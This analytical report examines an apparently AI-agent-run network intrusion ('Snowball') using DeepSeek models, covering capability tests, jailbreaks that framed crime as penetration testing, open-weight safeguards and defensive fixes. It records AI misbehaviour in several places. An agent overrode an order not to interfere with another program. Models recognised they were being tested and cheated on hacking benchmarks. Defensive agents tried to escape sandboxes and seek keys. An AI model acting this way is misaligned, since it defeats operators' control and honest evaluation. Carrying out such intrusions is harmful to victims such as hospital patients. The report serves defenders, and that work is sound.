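In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere. Snowball's operator put three machines off-limits. Unless the framework blocked their addresses, the operator was relying on the model to obey, and a model trying to finish a job may disobey. An operator can still stop an agent by shutting down the framework, which doesn't require the model's cooperation.

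Fangcun also found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it could behave worse in a real intrusion than these results suggest.

### How far agents get on a practice network

A two-week intrusion requires skill as well as willingness to help. AISI measured ability in two ways, starting with 70 short tasks from beginner to expert level. Each model had five attempts at a task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. In 2025 the best open-weight models had been six to ten months behind closed models.

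CAISI (2026) found a wider gap on a set of difficult hacking challenges. It estimated that V4-Pro could solve 32%, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models, but that figure also covers mathematics, science and other fields.

AISI's other test more closely resembles Snowball. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines on four subnets. An agent has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The table combines AISI's results with those in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

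| Model | Weights | Average steps out of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | Fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None reported |

V4-Pro's result is unimpressive for a model that is supposed to resemble the one behind a two-week intrusion. AISI could not tell from the results whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. If planning was the problem, a human could help a lot. Snowball's operator split the work into more than 70 sessions and set new objectives along the way, so the agent never had to plan the whole intrusion at once.

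V4-Pro is also extremely cheap. AISI estimated that one full run on the practice network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker could afford 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Suppose a cheap model had only a 2% chance of succeeding on each run. Over 71 independent runs, its chance of succeeding at least once would be:

1 − 0.98⁷¹ ≈ 76%

The runs would not be independent, because a step beyond the model's ability would stop it every time. But the calculation shows why average scores can understate the danger of a cheap model. If each of Snowball's 70 sessions had used as many tokens as a full run, the campaign would have cost about $83 at V4-Pro's price.

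The October Flash model may also be more capable than V4-Pro. DeepSeek reports that it scored 77.0 on DeepSWE, a software-development test, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (74.0) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0). DeepSeek chose this test, and CAISI found that V4-Pro did worse on tests that were not in the company's report. The operator could still have had a considerably better model than the one AISI put on the practice network.

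### From a practice network to a real one

The practice network is easier to attack than a real one. The agent starts with access, there is always a path to the end, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Snowball's agent had to get in first, and security software blocked it at least twice.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time on undefended practice networks. Adding AI defenders lowered that rate to between 0 and 55%. In one scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a simulated business, it cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

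Scores may also be too high because models cheat. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that the AI company Dreadnode found leading models doing so routinely on hacking tests. A model that finds a shortcut gets credit for an attack it may not be able to carry out.

But a badly maintained network can be easier than the practice one. On the practice network, an agent that fails at one step cannot reach the later ones, while an intruder in a large company can try another machine. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of having a weakness the agent can use:

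| Machines within reach | Chance that at least one is weak |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% |
| 300 | 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% |

Snowball's agent catalogued hundreds of assets, and the weaknesses it reportedly found were simple. Logging in to a database with its default password is much easier than most of the 32 steps in AISI's test, which uses a network that experts designed. A model could do poorly on that test and still do serious damage at a company with 13-year-old software. The results make Malbear's account plausible, but they can't confirm that the agent reached what it claimed to reach.

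### Why attackers choose DeepSeek

On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued a notice about ARTEX, a free framework that connects AI agents to a language model of the user's choice. Its creator said it was only for penetration testing, in which a company authorises somebody to attack its systems to find their weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI examined copies that attackers controlled and found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of capabilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

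None of the accounts links Snowball to ARTEX, but the notice is useful because it does not depend on Malbear's folder. It also fits the test results, since a model that refuses an openly criminal request may accept the same work when it is described as a penetration test. One series of ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, and in some intrusions the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

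In August, TeamT5 had reached a similar conclusion about Chinese hackers. The firm said in a Bloomberg story, republished by The Business Times, that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. One group used DeepSeek to write attack code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Both groups used DeepSeek for parts of an attack, which is much less than Snowball's operator asked of it.

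Infosecurity Magazine reports that the operator in Unit 42's July case mainly used DeepSeek, but had also set up four other Chinese models and briefly tried OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools. Unit 42 thought the operator was comparing tools to find the best ones.

DeepSeek's popularity with attackers partly reflects its popularity with everyone else. The October Flash model was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in the week after its release. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there. A model with that many legitimate users will turn up in many attacks even if criminals don't prefer it. Measuring a preference would require comparing DeepSeek's share of attacks with its share of ordinary use, and nobody has published that comparison.

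Price alone could explain much of why an operator running an agent for two weeks would choose DeepSeek, regardless of the model's safeguards. DeepSeek charges between $0.59 and $1.19 per million output tokens for its October model, compared with $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Claude Opus 5.

### The dispute over published weights

The main argument against publishing the weights of a capable hacking model is that the developer loses control of it. A company that keeps its model private can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban customers or withdraw the model. AISI argues that developers lose these options permanently when they release the weights. The released model still has its refusal training, but *The problem with DeepSeek*, a December 2025 commentary in Transformer, calls such safeguards trivial to remove from an open-weight model. FAR.AI's researchers add that a developer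 can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

But a company also has to use the control it has. FAR.AI ran all its tests through DeepSeek's own paid service, where DeepSeek could have filtered out a jailbreak that was already public but apparently had not. Publishing the model's weights did not prevent DeepSeek from filtering requests to that service.

Attackers can also get around bans. Amazon found ARTEX agents that spent about a month stealing API keys, the codes that let a program use an AI service and bill the key's owner. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the agents checked which keys worked and pooled them to pay for more attacks. If a provider closed one account, the agents could move to another. Stolen keys are still a nuisance for attackers because companies can cut them off, a problem attackers avoid if they run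 a private copy of the model, which needs no keys.

Defenders of open weights point out that attackers jailbreak closed models as well. TeamT5 described a group that used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company by posing as an engineer doing security tests. Anthropic's 2025 case involved a much larger campaign. Refusals fail on closed models too, but they are only one layer of protection. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own service, while DeepSeek could not detect misuse of a model running on somebody else's computer.

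The tests are less clear about how much safer the closed models themselves are. *Feyospace-v1* warns that companies add extra controls to the models they host, so a low rate of successful attacks may be due to those controls rather than the model's training. This is an argument against releasing weights openly, because a downloaded model comes without the controls. AISI's testers switched them off to measure the models' full ability, so its practice-network scores overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the leading American models.

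Defenders' need for open models is a better argument. Gallagher and colleagues report that after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used an open-weight model from Z.ai to investigate and repair the damage because it could not rely on an American one. An investigator has to read attack code and stolen data, and a model that refuses to read them is not much help. A hospital might also want to run a model on its own computers so that patient data stays on site.

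Closed-model companies could meet some of this need by giving vetted defenders wider access. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, called for companies and the government to expand access to AI for defence. AISI also sees the gap between closed and open models, currently about four to seven months, as time for defenders to prepare. Neither would have helped Snowball's victim much, because the agent exploited flaws from 2013 and 2020 that the provider had already had years to fix without AI.

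The flaws were also old enough that a competent human with ordinary tools could have exploited them, which is a reason not to blame the model too much. An FBI official told CyberScoop that the defences that would have stopped past attacks will stop those of the next 18 months. But old flaws often survive because nobody has looked for them. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, and warned that it lets even small groups run several campaigns at once. The model therefore probably made it more likely that somebody would exploit the flaws, although the provider was at fault for them.

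### Safeguards that could have applied to this operator

Nobody has established whether Snowball's operator ran a private copy of DeepSeek Flash or paid a company to run it, and the available safeguards depend almost entirely on which one it was.

| Safeguard | Private copy | DeepSeek's own service | Another company's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The operator could jailbreak it or remove it | The operator could jailbreak it | The operator could jailbreak it |
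| Filter for known jailbreaks | None | DeepSeek could add one | The host could add one |
| Monitoring for attacks | None | DeepSeek could read the requests | The host could read the requests |
| Account ban | None | Possible, but the operator could open another account | Possible, but the operator could switch hosts |
| Withdrawal of the model | Impossible | Possible on the service only | The host's decision |

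If the operator used a paid service, the 78,000-character jailbreak should have been fairly easy to catch, because part of it came from a public template and the company could search requests for passages from known templates. Length alone would be a poor test, since many legitimate programs send long instructions.

The host may even have had a system that recognised the repeated text. Providers save money by storing their work on the opening of a request and reusing it when the next request starts the same way. This also makes long jailbreaks cheap, so an operator would have little financial reason to shorten the prompt. If the prompt took up 78,000 tokens and the framework sent it 10,000 times, the total of 780 million tokens would cost about $1,357 without reuse and about $11 with it, at the V4-Pro prices that CAISI lists.

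Monitoring the agent's behaviour would have been harder, because authorised testers also scan networks and collect passwords. A company would have to ask customers who do this for proof of permission. But the campaign lasted more than two weeks, so even a slow check could have cut it short.

None of this would have affected a private copy. To affect one, DeepSeek would have had to act before publishing the weights, by training the model to be harder to misuse, testing it more thoroughly or deciding not to release it. Better refusal training might still only have delayed an operator willing to retrain the model.

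## Which defences failed and which would have helped

The provider and the organisations it hosted could have blocked much of the reported intrusion with ordinary measures, whichever model the operator used and wherever it ran. Any single measure might have failed to stop it, because the agent may have had more than one way in and it collected dozens of sets of credentials.

| Weak point | Ordinary measure | What it would probably have prevented | What the agent could still have tried |
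|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone platform | Install Cisco's August fix | Theft of files and keys from BroadWorks | The Liferay and JBoss servers, if they were open to the internet |
| Liferay host | Install the fix for the 2020 flaw | Control of a machine connected to several internal networks | The JBoss server |
| JBoss server | Retire it | The second foothold | Stolen credentials |
| Internal networks | Separate customers from one another and from management systems | Movement from a web server to a hospital database | Anything on the same network as a compromised machine |
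| Patient database | Change the default password | The reported route to the patient records | A stolen password for the same database |
| Monitoring backups | Encrypt them and store the key elsewhere | Access to details of customers' networks | Reading the file names |
| Endpoint alerts | Investigate blocked attacks promptly | Most of the intrusion, if the blocks came early | Using whatever it had already copied |

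### The interval between the fix and the attack

Cisco released its fix for the BroadWorks flaw on 19 August. The attack must have begun by about 25 October, 67 days later. The agent may not have used the flaw on its first day, so the provider could have had up to 81 days to install the fix, the interval between its release and Malbear's post. It would have had much less time if the attack took place in September and the folder then went unnoticed for weeks.

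The table compares four deadlines for installing fixes with three possible dates for the attack on BroadWorks. CISA gave US federal agencies 14 days from the day it listed the flaw, not from Cisco's release.

| Deadline after release | Fix installed by | Attack on 1 September | Attack on 1 October | Attack on 25 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 September | Too late by a day | In time | In time |
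| 30 days | 18 September | Too late | In time | In time |
| 60 days | 18 October | Too late | Too late | In time |
| 90 days | 17 November | Too late | Too late | Too late |

A monthly schedule would therefore have closed this route unless the attacker was quick. But a company that ranks fixes by urgency could easily have put this one off. The flaw's severity score of 7.5 is below the 9.0 threshold for critical flaws, and CISA listed it as exploited only after Malbear's post. The provider's release may also have been so old that the fix required a substantial upgrade. Telecoms test such upgrades carefully because a failed one can cut off customers' phones.

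Attackers try to exploit some other flaws too soon for a monthly patching schedule to protect against them. Moses reports that Amazon saw attempts to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. In October 2026 Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws four days before they became public.

### The servers that should have been gone

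Malbear advises treating any internet-exposed JBoss 6 server as compromised, which is stricter than telling the owner to update or replace it. An earlier intruder may have left a web shell, a small program that lets them send commands to the server later, and fixing the original flaw does not remove it. Cisco Talos' *jboss notifications*, an older notice to victims, describes about 600 additional machines on which attackers had exploited unpatched JBoss software and left web shells.

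An owner who follows Malbear's advice would disconnect the server, look for signs of intrusion, and replace every password and key stored on it. The US government has given similar advice about other obsolete products. CISA's *Threat Actors Chained Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Cloud Service Applications* tells owners of affected Ivanti appliances, one version of which no longer received fixes, to treat the credentials and sensitive data on them as compromised.

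Attackers could already automate every phase of an attack on JBoss and related software without AI, using a free tool called JexBoss (CERT, 2018). In a test archived by CISA, US government analysts ran it against a vulnerable copy of JBoss 6.1.0. Snowball's agent attacked the RichFaces component, so JexBoss might not have broken into this server. Still, the provider had at least eight years' warning that such servers were easy targets.

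The provider also could not rely on an old server going unnoticed. Amazon measures how soon someone contacts a newly connected decoy. Computertrends reports that the median time fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

### Customer networks, passwords and backups

Control of the Liferay host would have been much less useful to the agent if the provider had put its web servers on a separate network and allowed only the connections they needed.

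Separating customers from management systems is harder, because a monitoring system has to contact every machine it monitors. A provider can limit the damage by running a separate monitoring server for each customer, or by giving the monitoring server passwords that only work for collecting measurements. Either arrangement costs more to maintain than one shared system, which is probably why providers are tempted to share.

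The backups needed separate protection. Encryption would have stopped the agent from reading them, but only if the key was stored elsewhere. If the agent did read them, the affected customers would need to change any passwords in the backups, even if their own servers showed no sign of a break-in.

Even the apparently simplest fix, changing the hospital database's default password, can be awkward, because somebody first has to know that the database exists, and every program that logs in with the old password then needs the new one. The published accounts don't say whether the hospital, the provider or a software supplier was responsible for changing it. In a hosting arrangement, each may assume that another has done it.

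### Alerts and internal traffic

Endpoint security partly worked, blocking the agent at least twice. Any failure was in the response to those blocks. An attempt to exploit PwnKit is a strong warning sign, because an administrator who already has full access to a machine doesn't need an exploit to get it. Anyone investigating that alert would have had good reason to disconnect the machine and check what else it had contacted.

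Infosecurity Magazine reports that Malbear also recommended watching internal traffic for tunnelling. This would have complemented the antivirus software, because even a newly written tool has to send traffic. A web server that suddenly connects to a hospital database looks suspicious whatever program opened the connection. The Liferay host would have been hard to monitor this way, since it may have had legitimate reasons to contact several networks.

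Two weeks is not an unusually long time for an intruder to go unnoticed. Mandiant found that the attackers behind BRICKSTORM, malware used for spying, stayed undetected for 393 days on average. Those attackers chose appliances that could not run endpoint security and tried to leave few traces. Snowball's agent triggered at least two blocks, so it may have lasted two weeks more because of the defenders' inattention than because it hid well.

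### What an agent changes for defenders

A security team that works 40 hours a week is absent for 76% of the week. An agent, unlike a human intruder, doesn't need sleep and can work through those nights and weekends. Cisco Talos expects attackers to exploit flaws sooner and without rest.

Agents also recover from failures quickly. CX Today's *First Fully Autonomous AI Ransomware Campaign Raises the Stakes for Enterprise Cybersecurity* reports that JADEPUFFER's agent failed to create an administrator account, worked out the likely cause, rewrote its code and succeeded 31 seconds later. On the Amazon decoy, the attacker's longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy.

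The next table compares two published paces with illustrative delays between an alert and the defender's response. The faster pace comes from the decoy, and the slower one from the Cairn agents that spent 16 hours on a university database.

| Delay before anyone acts | At 94 actions in 12.7 minutes | At 148 actions in 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 74 actions | 1 or 2 actions |
| 1 hour | 444 actions | 9 actions |
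| 15 hours, overnight | About 6,660 actions | 139 actions |

The two columns count actions differently, since each of the 148 actions was a series of operations, but speed clearly varies greatly with the task. Defenders who took an hour to respond would have been too late to stop the Cairn agents from exploiting MONAI Label, which took 11 minutes, but could have interrupted the average successful task in NorForge's largest group of attacks, which took nearly 23 hours. In Snowball, someone who read an early alert the next morning could still have prevented most of the agent's two weeks of work.

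The agent needed little from its operator, which may matter more than the speed because one person can run several intrusions at once. Defenders can therefore expect more attempts, including many against organisations that a human attacker would not have thought worth the time.

### Automatic responses and false alarms

In its report on the Cairn attacks, dated 20 November according to Mynavi News, Amazon recommends letting some alerts trigger a response without waiting for a person. According to Help Net Security's summary, defenders should prioritise high-confidence detections for automatic response, and people should oversee the outcomes instead of reviewing every action. The response might isolate a machine from the network or suspend an account. In Snowball, a rule that isolated any server after a blocked PwnKit attack could have shut the agent out of that machine within seconds.

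The drawback of an automatic response is that a false alarm can interrupt a working service. Isolating a telecom's telephone platform by mistake could cut off its business customers' calls, and isolating a hospital database could leave doctors without patient records.

Some invented numbers show why Amazon limits its advice to high-confidence detections. Suppose a provider has 500 servers and suffers two real intrusions a year, both of which trigger an isolation:

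| Chance of a false alarm per server per day | False isolations a year | Share of isolations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 500 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 183 | 2 in 185, or about 1% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 500 × 365 × 0.00001 ≈ 2 | 2 in 4, or about 50% |

The less reliable rule would interrupt a service every other day, and staff would probably soon turn the rule off. An attacker who learned how such a rule worked could also trigger it to shut down a service.

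A provider can limit disruption by choosing a milder response, such as blocking new connections from the Liferay host to internal databases while leaving the public website running. It could reserve full isolation for machines it can do without for an hour.

Handing the response to an AI agent would bring further risks. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon's cloud business, told Computertrends that defensive agents given impossible tasks try absurd things, such as breaking out of their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) and looking for other keys. A fixed rule is less flexible than an agent but easier to predict.

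### The Spanish agency's notice

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, published similar advice two months before Malbear's findings came out. Its *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, dated 14 September 2026, announced the first personal-data breach reported to the agency in which an AI agent had apparently carried out the attack. The agent searched generic files for weaknesses, logged in and then, by itself, found a flaw in the application that let it alter personal data and view invoices.

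The account comes from the affected organisation, which makes it a useful counterpart to Snowball, where the evidence comes from the attacker's side. The agency cautioned that it still had to analyse the information. Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque ejecutado* (2026) adds that a person chose the target and started the tool, and that the first reported case may not be the first that occurred. La Región's *Primer ataque notificado de una IA que entró en la Agencia Protección* (2026) mistakenly identifies the agency itself as the victim.

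The agency gave organisations four pieces of advice, which ITPro's *Spain says it has seen first AI agent hack* sets out in English:

- Include attacks that AI assists or carries out in risk assessments.
- Reconsider response times, because procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow.
- Protect accounts, keys and access tokens, especially those with excessive permissions.
- Keep human supervision, but support it with detection and containment that work quickly enough.

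The advice on credentials fits Snowball best, because the agent had dozens of sets of stolen credentials, and these are much less useful if each works on only one system. Revising the risk assessment would probably have helped least, since default passwords are a known danger whether or not the attacker is an AI.

### Poor hygiene or a new capability

Amar Ujala concludes that the victims' old mistakes mattered more in Snowball than the attacker's new technology. The evidence for this is strong. Every flaw the agent reportedly exploited probably already had a fix, and the hospital database needed only a new password. After studying the Cairn attacks, Unit 42 likewise recommended better control of accounts, fewer exposed systems and regular patching. Unit 42's earlier DeepSeek case also supports the conclusion, because ordinary settings on the targets were enough to defeat the agent.

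But that same agent took minutes to do targeting work that Unit 42 estimated would take hundreds of hours manually, Help Net Security reports. According to Campus Technology, Sysdig found none of the individual techniques in the JADEPUFFER attack new or sophisticated, but thought the attack significant because an agent had combined them into a complete extortion operation against neglected systems. Moses cites a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries as an example of how AI helps even unsophisticated attackers.

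The cost of an attack connects the two views, because an agent could make it profitable to exploit poor security hygiene that criminals had previously left alone. Suppose a person would need 40 hours, at $50 an hour, to find and combine the weaknesses in an unfamiliar network, and could expect to make $500 from it. The attack would cost $2,000, so a criminal after money wouldn't attempt it. If an agent could do the same work for $50, the attack would be profitable, even though the network was no less secure than before.

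This may already be happening. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* states that the method of the 2025 espionage campaign has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that free agent frameworks now provide much of the necessary software. Gambit's researchers argue that even fast patching is no longer enough. They advise companies to identify the systems their revenue depends on and prove that they can restore those systems during an attack.

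Gambit's advice that patching is not enough makes sense for flaws that nobody has fixed yet, such as the one in MONAI Label. It is less relevant to Snowball, where the provider apparently hadn't patched its systems. The intrusion therefore worked mostly because basic security was missing, though cheap agents better explain why anyone bothered to look for such old weaknesses.

The provider could test that second explanation by checking the JBoss server for older web shells. If human intruders had broken in years earlier, the weakness was already worth exploiting without an agent. The case that AI made the difference would be much stronger if the server had been exposed for a decade and the agent was the first to get in.
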